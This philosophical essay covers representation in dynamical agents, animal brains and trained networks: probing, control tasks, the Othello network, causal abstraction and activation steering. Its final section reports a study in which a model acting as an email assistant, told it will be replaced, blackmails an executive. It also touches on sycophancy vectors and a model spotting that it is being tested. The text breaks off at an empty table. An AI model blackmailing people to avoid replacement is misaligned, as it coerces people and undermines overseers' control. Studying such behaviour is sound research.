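Andy Clark and Toribio had introduced the idea of representation-hungry problems. In *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, Clark called Beer's work a tour de force of detailed dynamical modelling. But Beer granted that his task might not be representation-hungry enough, because the object is always in view.

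Mirolli (2012), in *Representations in Dynamical Embodied Agents*, followed up this doubt by looking in agents like Beer's for internal states that stood in for something, which is what he took representing to mean. He found none in his first experiment, but the task was a poor test because agents with no internal states could also do well at it. He then modified the task so that it was more likely to require representations, and this time the agents' internal states did count as representations.

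An agent may still rely on internal states in a task that others manage without them. Beer's agent does, since its performance dropped sharply when he made its interneurons respond faster, so that they retained less from one moment to the next. But Mirolli's results suggest that the absence of representations in such agents has more to do with the task than with their being dynamical systems.

### Comparing an object with one that has gone

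In a 2015 study, Beer and Paul Williams used a more demanding task. The agent watches one object fall, then must catch a second falling object if it is smaller than the first and avoid it otherwise. They analysed the same agent twice, once with information theory and once with dynamical systems theory.

The informational analysis measured how much information the neurons' states carried, at each moment, about each object's size and about which object was smaller. To see how these quantities differ, suppose in an invented example that the first object has size 2 or 4 and the second has size 1, 3 or 5, with all six combinations equally likely. The second object is smaller in three of the six, so learning which is smaller provides 1 bit of information. Knowing only the first size provides about 0.08 bits of this information, and knowing only the second provides about 0.67. Knowing both provides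 the full bit, more than the sum of the two. A rise in the neurons' information about which object is smaller can therefore show when the agent combines the sizes.

The dynamical analysis, like Beer's earlier one, found where the network would settle if the sensory input at each moment stayed fixed. Early in the second object's fall, the network was heading for a single attractor whatever the objects' sizes. Later there were two, one for catching and one for avoiding. Such a change in the number or kind of attractors is called a bifurcation. The one-unit switch also goes through one when a strong enough input removes its lower resting state.

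The bifurcation explains how modest differences between the network's states can lead to opposite movements, but it does not by itself show that some of those differences come from the size of an object that is no longer there. The informational analysis shows this without explaining how the difference turns into a movement. Each analysis supplies something the other lacks, which partly answers Chemero's challenge. However, the informational analysis adds information about the first object, and information alone does not amount to content.

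The record of the first object's size need not be entirely in the neurons either. Both largely disembodied and strongly embodied strategies evolve for this task, according to the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences' announcement of a talk by Beer, *information and dynamics in brain body environment systems*. For example, an embodied agent could end up in a different place after a large object than after a small one, so its position would store the size. In *Information and Dynamics in Brain-Body-Environment Systems*, Beer asks under what conditions we "wish to say" that an internal state represents. That wording allows the answer to depend partly on us.

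### Information that the sensors do not give

One proposal is to count only the information that an agent's internal states have about the world over and above what its sensors are currently providing. Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, turned this into a measure they called R. If E is the state of the environment, M the agent's internal state and S the state of its sensors, then

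R = I(E; M | S) = Σ p(e, m, s) log₂ [p(e, m | s) / (p(e | s) p(m | s))]

R is the mutual information between the environment and the internal state, given the state of the sensors. A camera's internal states depend entirely on the light reaching it, so they add no information about the environment beyond what its sensors provide, and R is zero.

For the one-unit switch, let E be the side of the last flash and M the sign of x. After the flash the sensors always read zero, so knowing them makes no difference, and R equals the ordinary mutual information between E and M, which is 1 bit. A pure reflex agent turns toward a light only while the light is on. After the flash its motors are off whichever side the light was on, so the ratio in the formula is 1, its logarithm is 0, and R is 0 bits.

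During the flash, R is zero for both agents because their sensors already reveal the side of the flash. By this measure, the switch represents the side only after the light goes out. That fits the idea that a representation stands in for something absent, but it also means that an internal state can begin to represent something without changing.

The measure has two other odd consequences. If someone cuts the wire from the switch to the motors, R is still 1 bit, even though nothing uses the switch's state any more. And if the reflex has a slow connection that keeps its motors running for half a second after the light goes off, R is 1 bit for that half second, although few people would say that the slow connection gives the reflex a memory.

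Marstaller and colleagues applied R to agents that had to catch small blocks and avoid large ones. The blocks fell diagonally, and each agent had four sensors with a gap in the middle, so most sensor readings were ambiguous and the agent had to compare readings from different times. They evolved two kinds of network, each with ten hidden units, and ran each kind 200 times for 10,000 generations. One was an ordinary neural network. The other, which they called a Markov brain, consisted of units that were on or off and followed logical rules.

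On average, R and success both rose over the generations in both kinds of network, and the Markov brains reached higher values of each. In 18 of their 200 runs, the Markov brains correctly caught or avoided the block from all 80 starting arrangements, while the best neural networks got 77 right. The Markov brains' movements became easier to predict from their latest sensor readings early in evolution, then harder, as the movements came to depend more on internal states.

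Marstaller and colleagues found a clear link between R and fitness in only one of their two kinds of agent. When they compared the 200 runs at the end of evolution, the correlation was 0.55 among the Markov brains and −0.10, which was not statistically significant, among the neural networks. They suggest that memories form less easily in neural networks, but part of the difference may come from the measurement. Before calculating R, they reduced each hidden unit's activation to 0 or 1, depending on whether it was below zero. They argue that this introduces no bias, but their argument holds only when activations are divided into very fine steps. Using just two values discards any information in how strongly a unit was active, so the resulting R can be too low but not too high.

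One of the perfect Markov brains contained something much like the one-unit switch. When unit 4 was off, a block at the first sensor turned unit 6 on, and unit 6 stayed on after the block had left that sensor, until unit 4 came on and reset it. Marstaller and colleagues worked out the rules for every unit that mattered in this network but still called its strategy "epistemically opaque", because it is hard to see from the rules how the network solves the task. R helps here because it can show which units carry information about a block's size or direction. Marstaller and colleagues found that this information was usually spread over several units.

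But they themselves chose which features to look for, and acknowledged that this introduced a bias. R measures how much information a state carries about a feature, not whether the agent uses that information. It is useful for finding candidate representations, which then need to be tested with experiments.

### The fly's compass

A fruit fly's brain contains a ring of neurons in which one patch, known as the bump, is active at a time. In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman recorded these neurons while flies walked on a ball in front of a visual display. As a fly turned relative to a landmark, the bump moved around the ring. In the dark, the bump kept following the fly's turns, though with growing error, and stayed in place when the fly stood still.

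In the standard model, neurons that are close together on the ring excite one another, and active neurons inhibit the rest. The excitation sustains the bump, and the inhibition prevents a second one from persisting. The network therefore has a ring of resting states, one for each heading, whereas the switch has only two. When Sung Soo Kim and colleagues tested this in 2017 by using light to activate neurons elsewhere on the ring, the old bump faded and a new one replaced it.

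That experiment was about the dynamics of the ring, but in 2019 Jonathan Green and colleagues asked what the bump does for the fly. They waited until a fly was walking steadily in one direction, then moved its bump. The fly turned in the direction that would return the bump to its earlier position. In 2024 Peter Mussells Pires and colleagues identified neurons that carry the direction the fly is trying to go in, and others that combine this goal with the heading. By activating the goal neurons, they could make flies walk in directions the experimenters had chosen.

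A simple version of the steering rule makes the fly's turning speed proportional to sin(goal − heading). If the goal is at 90° and the fly is facing 60°, the rule gives sin 30° = 0.5, a moderate turn toward the goal. If someone moves the bump to the position for 150° while the fly is facing 60°, the rule gives sin(−60°) = −0.87, and the fly turns hard away from its goal.

The bump is clearly a mediating state, though not a symbol in the classical sense, since it has no parts that could occur in other expressions. It also plausibly meets Gładziejewski's four conditions for a structural representation. Nearby positions on the ring correspond to nearby headings, and the steering depends on the difference between the heading and the goal. The bump works in the dark, and visual input can correct it when a landmark comes back into view. An agent with this circuit is the kind imagined earlier, with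 many resting states and a comparison between them.

As with the four places in the town, the structure doesn't determine which state stands for what. A given position may correspond to facing the landmark in one fly and facing away from it in another. Flies can also learn a new pairing, so the pairing must depend on experience.

Here the representational description does explain what different flies have in common. Each fly compares its heading with its goal, even though the same bump position goes with different directions in different flies. A complete set of equations for one fly's brain, body and surroundings would predict its turns without mentioning headings, but it would not show this similarity. The description also explains why a fly with a displaced bump goes the wrong way while everything downstream of the bump works normally. The fly steers correctly for the heading its bump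 indicates, but that heading is wrong. Someone who accepts Egan's view can call this description a gloss, but it helped researchers decide what to move and predict which way the fly should turn.

### Keeping the eyes still

When your head turns, your eyes turn the other way so you keep looking at the same thing. If the head turns left at 20° per second for half a second, the eyes have to move 10° to the right and then stay there. The inner ear signals only how fast the head is turning, and the signal stops when the head does. David Robinson inferred that something in the brain must add up velocity over time to get position, before anyone had located the neurons that do it. Those neurons are in the brainstem, and many of them keep firing at a steady rate that depends on where the eyes point.

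The usual model resembles the switch without its squashing function:

τ dE/dt = −E + wE + input

E is the stored position, and τ is roughly how long a single neuron's activity would take to fade by itself. If the feedback w is exactly 1, the two terms in E cancel and E stays at any value it reaches, so the resting states form a line. With τ = 0.1 seconds and w = 0.995, the stored position fades with a time constant of τ/(1 − w) = 20 seconds, but if w falls to 0.9, the time constant is only 1 second. If w is greater than 1, the eyes drift outward.

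Experiments support the model's main idea. When Stephen Cannon and Robinson damaged the relevant area in monkeys, the animals' eyes slid back toward the centre after each movement. In 2004 Guy Major and colleagues moved the surroundings of goldfish so that a steady gaze appeared to drift. The fish adjusted, and their eyes then drifted in the dark.

Like the bump, E lasts after its cause has gone, and the relations among its values matter, because a command for a 10° movement has to add the same amount to E wherever the eyes are. Oron Shagrir argued in 2012 that E is a structural representation because the neural states are related to their inputs in the same mathematical way as eye position is to eye velocity. But E matches the position of the eyes mainly because it holds them there. If E has content, "keep the eyes at 10°" fits better than "the eyes are at 10°".

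Robinson learned what to look for from the description of the circuit as an integrator, which also explains what the feedback is for. But integration is a mathematical function, and we need to refer to the eyes only to explain what the sum is used for. Egan's account of content fits this circuit better than it fits the fly's compass. Calling E a representation of eye position is reasonable, but it adds little to saying that the circuit integrates velocity and drives the eye muscles. Calling the angle of the governor's arms a representation adds similarly little.

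### Reaching

In the 1980s Apostolos Georgopoulos and his colleagues found that many neurons in a monkey's motor cortex fire most when the animal reaches in a particular direction. Adding up the neurons' preferred directions as vectors, each weighted by how strongly the neuron fires, gives roughly the direction of the reach. This suggests that the neurons represent direction, but their activity also varies with force, speed and posture, so the same recordings could support several accounts of what the neurons represent.

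Mark Churchland and colleagues offered a dynamical account in 2012. They found that as a reach began, the state of the neural population tended to rotate through its state space, although the arm itself was not moving in a circle. In a plane with coordinates x and y, the simplest equations for such a rotation are

dx/dt = −ωy and dy/dt = ωx

Here ω is the speed of rotation. The activity before the movement sets the starting point, and the rotation then produces rising and falling patterns from which commands to the muscles can be built. On this account, a neuron's firing doesn't have to stand for any particular feature of the movement.

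Some of the evidence is less clear than it first looked. Mikhail Lebedev and colleagues showed in 2019 that the same analysis finds rotations whenever neurons fire one after another. In 2020 Britton Sauerbrei and colleagues found that mice need continuing input from the thalamus to keep a reach going, so the motor cortex's activity does not unfold from its starting state alone.

A 2025 study by Emily Oby and colleagues gives the dynamical account stronger support. They connected monkeys' motor cortex to a computer cursor and rewarded the animals for producing their usual sequence of neural states in reverse, which the monkeys could not do. If the states were only a code for directions, there would be no obvious reason for them to occur in one order and not the other. The result suggests that the connections among the neurons limit how their activity can unfold. The dynamics therefore explain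 more about activity during a reach than the claim that neurons represent direction, even though a decoder can read the direction from that activity.

Preparation for a movement differs because the activity concerns something that hasn't happened. Jonathan Michaels and colleagues reported in 2025 that when monkeys had a cue about which way something would probably push their arm, the activity in their motor areas varied with the probability of each direction. The cue also improved their response to the push. An expected push may never come, so it can't be what causes the activity. A dynamicist can describe the activity as just the starting point of the next trajectory, but to explain why it changes with the odds, and why the monkey is worse prepared when the push comes from the unlikely side, we have to mention what the monkey expects.

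## Testing whether a hidden state of a trained network represents anything

Experimenters moved the bump in a fly's brain and watched which way the fly turned. Researchers can do the same with a trained network more easily, because they can read and change every activation. In machine learning, people often call any pattern of hidden activation a representation. But Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, points out that many explanations of network behaviour require a stronger sense of the word. Suppose a network wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it treated "waltzes" as a verb. This can be true only if some state of the network represents parts of speech and misrepresented the part of speech of "waltzes". Researchers usually begin checking such claims by reading the property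 off the activations, but they disagree about what more they need to show.

### How a probe works

To train a probe, researchers run the network on many labeled inputs, such as words tagged with their parts of speech, and record the activations of one layer. Keeping the network's weights fixed, they then train a small model, the probe, to predict the label from the activations, and test it on activations from new inputs.

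The simplest kind is a linear probe. For each label k, it multiplies every activation by a weight and adds the results to get a score s_k. It then turns the scores into probabilities:

p_k = e^(s_k) / Σ_j e^(s_j)

If the probe scores "noun" 2 and "verb" 0, it gives them probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12. Its loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave the correct label, so the loss is about 0.18 bits if the word was a noun and 3.07 bits if it was a verb. Training adjusts the probe's weights to reduce the average loss.

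The average loss also sets a minimum for how much information the layer carries about the property. Harding uses the fact that a probe's expected loss can't be smaller than the uncertainty that remains about the property once the activations are known. If nouns and verbs are equally common, the uncertainty starts at 1 bit, so a probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits shows that the layer carries at least 0.8 bits. A probe's failure is much weaker evidence that the layer lacks the information, because a different probe might succeed.

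The information a probe finds in a hidden state may already have been in the input. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) observes that if a layer preserves everything about the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. A good score may then reflect what the probe learned rather than anything the network did.

### Control tasks and untrained networks

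Hewitt and Liang worked with ELMo, a language network from 2018. The real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. Grammar is no help with these labels, so a probe has to memorize which label goes with which word. They then defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

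| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

On the real task, the three probes are almost equally accurate. But the one with 1,000 hidden units could learn the random labels nearly as well as the real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. On a harder task, finding which word each word depends on grammatically, this probe did slightly better on the control (93.0%) than on the real task (92.3%). It also often labelled "Systems" in the company name "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, a mistake the linear probe made much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the larger probe combined two features, being a name and ending in "s", that the linear probe could not easily combine.

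Another check is to probe a network with random weights and compare selectivity as well as accuracy, since accuracy alone can hide what training added. A linear probe labelled 96.3% of words correctly from an untrained network and 96.6% from ELMo's second layer, but its selectivity was 20.6 on the untrained network and 31.4 on ELMo's layer. Individual words were easier to identify from the untrained network, so the probe could rely more on memorizing their usual labels. It was just as accurate with ELMo's second layer, where it had less opportunity to memorize.

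*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task gives "love" the same label everywhere, although the word is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. It argues that the control is therefore unlike language and rewards pure memorization. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on the control is due only to the probe. Its method scored 74.48% on a control task, only about 20 points below its score on the real task, even though another test had suggested that it was the most selective of the methods compared. In practice, the choice of criterion may matter less than these objections suggest. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) found that selectivity and a rival criterion led to largely the same choice of probes in English, French and Spanish.

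A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still presents high selectivity as a sign that the network "genuinely encodes" the property. That is reasonable if "encodes" means that the information is present and easy to read. But high selectivity does not show that the network uses the information. A probe could read x perfectly even after someone cut the switch's wire to the motors.

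### The Othello network

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known attempt to show both that a network's hidden state carries information and that the network uses it. Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour.

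The network was a small transformer with eight layers of 512 units. It received games as lists of moves, such as "C5" or "D6", and learned to predict a legal next move. Nobody gave it the rules, a picture of the board, or any information about which squares were neighbours. One version trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and another on about 110,000 games from championships. The first version's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time and the second's 5.17%, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network.

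To check that the network had not simply memorized games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible openings. It still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time on test games that included this opening.

They then trained probes to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. Linear probes were wrong at least 20.4% of the time on the network trained with random games, not much better than their error of about 27% on a network with random weights. With one hidden layer, the probes' error fell to 1.7% in the trained network's seventh layer but stayed at about 26% on the randomly weighted network. This difference must come from training, since the probes were of the same kind.

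Li and colleagues next adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output matched a board with one disc changed. They repeated this in each later layer because later layers also draw on earlier activations that still fit the original board. Changing a disc can make a legal move illegal. Suppose black is to move and one row contains an empty square, a white disc and a black disc, in that order. Black can play on the empty square because this traps the white disc. If the white disc were black, the move would be legal only if it trapped discs in another direction. Li and colleagues then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board.

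They did this 1,000 times with boards that could occur in a real game. After the edit, the network made an average of 0.12 errors per board, counting both illegal moves it included and legal moves it left out. Without the edit, its predictions would have averaged 2.68 errors when compared with the altered board. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game could reach, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06. The second result is more impressive because the network had not been trained on any game that led to such a board.

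### Mine and yours

The linear probes had failed because they were trained to identify the colour of each disc. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead probed the same network for whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with about 75% for one trained on black and white.

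A probe could recover a disc's colour from the network's state only if it could combine whose disc it was with whose turn it was in a nonlinear way. Suppose m is 1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for one that belongs to the opponent, and t is 1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. Then m × t is 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. A linear probe can only add up weighted activations, and no weighted sum of m and t equals their product.

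Nanda and colleagues could then edit the board encoded in the network's activations by adding a single vector to them at each layer. Changing a disc from "yours" to "mine" left 0.10 errors per board, about the same as the older method. Removing a disc by adding a vector in the "empty" direction left 0.02.

From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one in which the probes could recover the whole board. Most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so the network may rely on a shortcut. Yet edits to the board still worked in late positions, with 0.112 errors on average, which suggests that the network uses both the board and a shortcut.

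The Othello result is not peculiar to one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game. They report recovering the board layout with up to 99% accuracy without labelled examples, and found that the models had learned very similar features. However, Keyon Vafa and colleagues reported in 2025 that when they trained an Othello network further to produce whole boards, it often got squares wrong in ways that left the legal next moves unchanged. The network may keep track of only as much of the board as it needs for its next prediction.

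### Information, use and misrepresentation

Harding proposes three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. Harding offers these conditions as building blocks that theories can develop in different ways, and gives a test for each condition.

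The test for information is a successful probe, and the Othello network passes it.

Showing that a network uses information about a property requires an intervention. The experimenter removes that information, leaves everything else as it was, and checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. For example, if the property is whether the subject of a sentence is singular, a network that had strongly preferred "is" after "the man with the children" should become unsure between "is" and "are". If it switches confidently to "was", which is also singular, its predictions may be worse, but not because it has lost track of singular and plural.

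It is hard to change the information about only one property, because the same activations carry information about many. An experimenter who tries to remove information about a noun's number might also scramble information about the sentence's grammatical structure. Harding therefore recommends training probes for other properties, checking that the edit barely changes their outputs, and comparing the edit with random edits of the same size.

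The Othello network does well on this condition too, though the edits replaced one state of a square with another instead of removing the information. The predictions changed as the altered boards required. Li and colleagues also designed each edit to change only one square, so the rest of the board served as a control. But the edits could have changed other things in the activations. For example, Nanda and colleagues found a separate direction for discs that had just changed colour. Subtracting it also moved the network's predictions toward an altered board, reducing the errors from 1.686 to 0.486. Researchers who edit the board without checking this direction cannot be sure whether the predictions changed because of the board edit or because of a change along this direction.

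Misrepresentation is less clear. After an edit, the network's state fits a different board from the one in the actual game, and its predictions follow the state, so the state can in principle be false. Harding's test for an actual misrepresentation is to correct the state in a case where the network fails without any edit, and check whether the output improves.

The network trained on random games is a poor subject for this test because its top prediction is illegal only about once in 10,000 moves. The network trained on championship games would provide many more cases, since its top prediction is illegal about once in 20 moves. If correcting a square in its hidden state turned an illegal prediction into a legal one, we could say that the network had represented that square incorrectly. This would also help to interpret the probes' remaining errors. A probe with 99.6% accuracy gets about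 one square wrong in every four boards, and without further evidence we can't tell whether the mistake is the probe's or the network's.

Not everyone makes misrepresentation a condition. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions he thinks are jointly sufficient: the state carries information about a feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in producing that behaviour. "Robust" here means that small changes in circumstances don't disrupt the behaviour. He deliberately doesn't require success, since someone who always holds her map of Toronto upside down will reliably get lost but still has a map. The Othello network plausibly meets all four conditions, since it predicts legal moves even after openings it never saw in training.

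The example of the upside-down map is a good reason not to require success on every occasion, but a weaker reason to drop the notion of error. We call the traveller lost only by comparing where the map took her with where she wanted to go.

### Causal abstraction

Editing one square tests one state at a time, whereas causal abstraction, a method developed by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, tests whether a whole algorithm describes what a network does. Researchers map each variable in the algorithm onto some part of the network's state. They then change a variable in the algorithm, make the matching change in the network, and check whether both give the same output.

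Suppose a network receives two prices and a budget and outputs whether someone can afford both items. It might add the prices and compare the total with the budget, or it might subtract the first price from the budget and compare what is left with the second price. Both algorithms always give the same answers, so the network's behaviour alone does not show which one it uses.

Now run the network twice:

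| | First price | Second price | Budget | Total | Left after first item | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 3 | 4 | 10 | 7 | 7 | yes |
| Run B | 6 | 8 | 20 | 14 | 14 | yes |

The researcher copies the part of the hidden state that is supposed to hold the intermediate result from run B into run A, then lets run A continue. If that part holds the total, the network should compare 14 with the budget of 10 and answer no. If it holds the money left after the first item, the network should compare 14 with the second price of 4 and answer yes. Researchers usually measure success by the share of such swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

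The hard part is finding where in the network the variable might be, because it may be spread over many units, as the parts of a tensor product are. Researchers therefore usually train a linear map to find directions in state space for the variables, choosing those that make the swaps succeed most often.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the map to be linear. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter and colleagues proved that without some such restriction, almost any network can be matched to any algorithm. Their proof makes five main assumptions:

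- There are at most countably many possible inputs.
- Different inputs always put each layer into different states.
- From the states of each layer, the network can still reach every possible output.
- The network has enough layers to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network gives the same answers as the algorithm.

The example with the prices shows roughly why this is enough. Since every input produces a different hidden state, an unrestricted map can act as a dictionary that pairs each state with the algorithm's values for that input. After the swap, the algorithm has a total of 14 and a budget of 10, so it answers no. The dictionary only needs to pair those values with some unused hidden state from which the rest of the network happens to answer no. A different dictionary does the same for the algorithm that subtracts. The swaps succeed perfectly only because whoever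 wrote the dictionary had already worked out the answers.

The problem also arises without the assumption that the network gives the right answers. Sutter and colleagues trained flexible maps on language models with random weights, which could not complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The maps still achieved 100% agreement with an algorithm that could. Mappings are again too easy to find, as when someone chooses relations to make four coins match four places in a town, but here the mapping has passed a test that was supposed to involve causes.

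The most common reply is to allow only linear maps. A linear map can do little calculation of its own, so its success is better evidence about the network. Sutter and colleagues object that this restriction relies on an assumption about how networks store information, which causal abstraction doesn't supply. In the Othello network, for example, a researcher who allowed only linear maps and looked for black and white pieces would have wrongly concluded that the network had no usable record of the board.

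Harding gives a better reason for the restriction. A probe stands in for the way the rest of the network might read the state, so its map should resemble something the later layers could do. Harding therefore suggests counting only probes that are linear and no larger than necessary. These limits can be relaxed if there is evidence that a particular network reads its states in a more complicated way.

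Another reply is to require that the map work in new cases. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), Geiger, Harding and Icard connect the choice of mapping with generalization and prediction. A lookup table has no entry for an input that its author never considered, whereas a map that picked out a real variable should still work. The new cases have to differ in kind from the old ones, since a flexible map might also learn to handle new cases of the same kind. One can also fit the same kind of map to an untrained network, as Hewitt and Liang did with probes. If the map does equally well there, its success is not evidence about what training produced.

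These replies seem enough to save the method, but they change what its results mean. Agreement between a network and an algorithm is evidence only if there is also reason to think that the network, rather than the map, is responsible for the agreement.

### When similarity misleads

Researchers also compare whole sets of hidden states without proposing an algorithm. They measure how similar each pair of inputs is in one network's hidden states, do the same for another network, and check whether the two patterns of similarity match. The match has seemed closer between larger models, even when one processes text and the other pictures. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that such models are converging on the structure of a single underlying reality, an idea they called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

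Part of this agreement comes from how it is measured. Landau and Keren report that Gröger and colleagues (2026) proved that chance correlations become more numerous as models get larger. Depth could have this effect because deeper networks have more layers to compare. If one in a hundred comparisons between unrelated layers looked like a match by chance, comparing every layer of one 12-layer network with every layer of another would give 144 comparisons and about 1.4 false matches. Two 48-layer networks would give 2,304 comparisons and about 23 false matches. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for size, much of the reported convergence disappeared, but some agreement in local structure remained, such as which inputs are close neighbours.

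Even a perfect measure of the similarity between two networks would not determine what their states represent. Two networks can arrange their states in the same way because both have learned about the world or because both have picked up the same accidental pattern in their training data. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, makes the same point about a match between a network and some structure in the world. The match may be a coincidence, or it may exist only because the network tracks something else that shares that structure. As with a map, the match counts as representation only if the network uses it.

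Analyses of this kind can also mislead researchers about what a single network computes. Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to compute several features of their inputs and found that simple features accounted for more of the variation in hidden activity than complex ones, even when the networks computed both equally well. Features that a network learned earlier also tended to account for more of the variation.

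Suppose one unit takes the values 3 and −3 for a simple feature, and another takes 0.3 and −0.3 for a complex one. If the features are independent and equally balanced, the simple one accounts for 99% of the variance. Principal component analysis, which Elman used on his language network, would put the simple feature first, and a researcher might dismiss the complex one as noise. But a later layer can use both equally by giving the second unit ten times the weight of the first.

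In a 2025 paper, Lampinen and colleagues used homomorphic encryption as an extreme example. This technique lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. The computer would perform exactly the calculation its users wanted, but someone without the key would find no recognizable pattern in its states. Failing to find a representation is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks one. Finding a strong pattern is also weak evidence that the network relies on it.

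### What each test can establish

The tests correspond to different philosophical definitions of representation, which is one reason researchers who agree about a result can disagree about whether they have found one.

| Test | Definition it bears on | What a positive result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, with control task and untrained network | The information condition for a mediating state | Whether the network uses the information |
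| Editing a state and checking the output | Information used by a consumer, as Bechtel and Markman and Dietrich require | Which of several correlated properties the state is about |
| Correcting a state when the network fails | The possibility of error, as Dretske, Millikan and Shea require | Whether the task that defines failure belongs to the system or to the investigator |
| Causal abstraction with a restricted map | States that play the roles of variables in an algorithm, as on classical views and in Ramsey's input-output notion | Whether the variables refer to anything outside the calculation |
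| Similarity between sets of states | The shared structure that Gładziejewski requires | Whether the system exploits that structure |

Even the third test does not settle what a state represents, as the one-unit switch shows. Suppose the last flash was on the left but too brief to flip the switch, so x stays at +0.957 and the agent keeps turning right. An experimenter then sets x to −0.957, and the agent turns left and reaches the lamp. If the agent's task is to reach the lamp that flashed last, the change improved its performance, so x had misrepresented the side of the flash. But if its task is to follow only flashes long enough to flip the switch, x was right and the change made performance worse. The circuit and the experiment are the same in both cases. Harding accepts that content depends on the task and stipulates the task at the start.

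The same experiment would give identical results on the agent that came together by accident when parts fell off a shelf. Interventions reveal how a system works now, but on the historical theories, content also depends on how it came to work that way. The records of a network's training can supply some of that history, but they may not point to a single task. As Harding notes, many language models are first trained on large amounts of text and then trained further with different goals, and people also use them for tasks that no stage of training was designed for.

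## What the internal states of language models can be said to represent

Language models contain states that resemble those of the one-unit switch, because each goes with a regularity in behaviour. For example, a model's answers may become more flattering or more hostile when its activations lie further along a certain direction in its state space. Researchers can measure how far the activations lie along such a direction and can push them further. They often say that the direction represents a trait or an emotion. Harding's tests help to show whether this is right, but they don't settle what the state represents, or whether a system trained on text can represent anything except text.

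### How to find a trait in the activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token has a long list of activations, and every layer reads this list and adds to it. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a common way of finding a direction for a trait. Researchers run the model on prompts that bring out the trait and on others that don't, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other.

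Suppose, in an example with only two units, that the average is (3, 1) for flattering answers and (1, 2) for frank ones. The direction for flattery is then d = (2, −1). To measure flattery, researchers take the dot product of the model's state with d, which is 5 for the flattering average and 0 for the frank one. To steer the model, they add a multiple of the direction to its state:

x_steered = x + αd

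With α = 0.5, the frank average becomes (2, 1.5), which scores 2.5, halfway to flattery.

*Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) credits Chen and colleagues with extending such directions in 2025 to traits like sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. They called these directions persona vectors. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) used them in games such as the Dictator Game, where one player decides how much money to share with another. The experimenters had a second model rate each answer for the trait, measured the activations along the vector, and recorded the decision. Recording the decision is important because a model could write generously and share nothing. They then steered the model toward or away from the trait and repeated the measurements.

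Researchers can also use a direction to monitor a model. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports a direction linked to a model's default character as a helpful assistant. Models moved away from the assistant end when users deliberately prompted them to, but also in some ordinary conversations.

### The direction for desperation

The most detailed study of this kind is *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers work at Anthropic and studied one of its models, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories about each of 171 emotions and told it never to use the emotion's name or a direct synonym. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over the stories about that emotion and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They also removed patterns of activity that varied strongly in unemotional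 text.

A few weeks earlier, Keeman (2026) had objected in *Whether, Not Which* that studies of emotion in language models used texts with explicit emotion words, so they might have found detectors for the word "devastated" and not for devastation. Leaving out the emotion names partly answers this objection. A further experiment by Sofroniew and colleagues answers it more directly. They gave the model a message from someone who felt great after taking the painkiller Tylenol and wanted more, and changed only the dose. The score for "terrified" was higher for 8,000 mg, which is life-threatening, than for 1,000 mg. The difference appeared only in later layers, once the network had combined the number with the rest of the message.

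They then steered the model along these directions to see whether it used them. When they asked it to choose between activities, steering toward "blissful" on an activity raised that activity's Elo score, a rating borrowed from chess, by 212 points on average, and steering toward "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had liked two activities equally, steering on one of them would make it choose that one about 77% of the time for "blissful" and about 15% of the time for "hostile".

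In another test, the model played an email assistant at an invented company that learns it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The experimenters used an early version of the model because the final version too often identified the scenario as a test. They added or subtracted a vector only 5% as long as a typical activation vector.

| Steering | Runs in which the model blackmailed the executive |
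|---|---|
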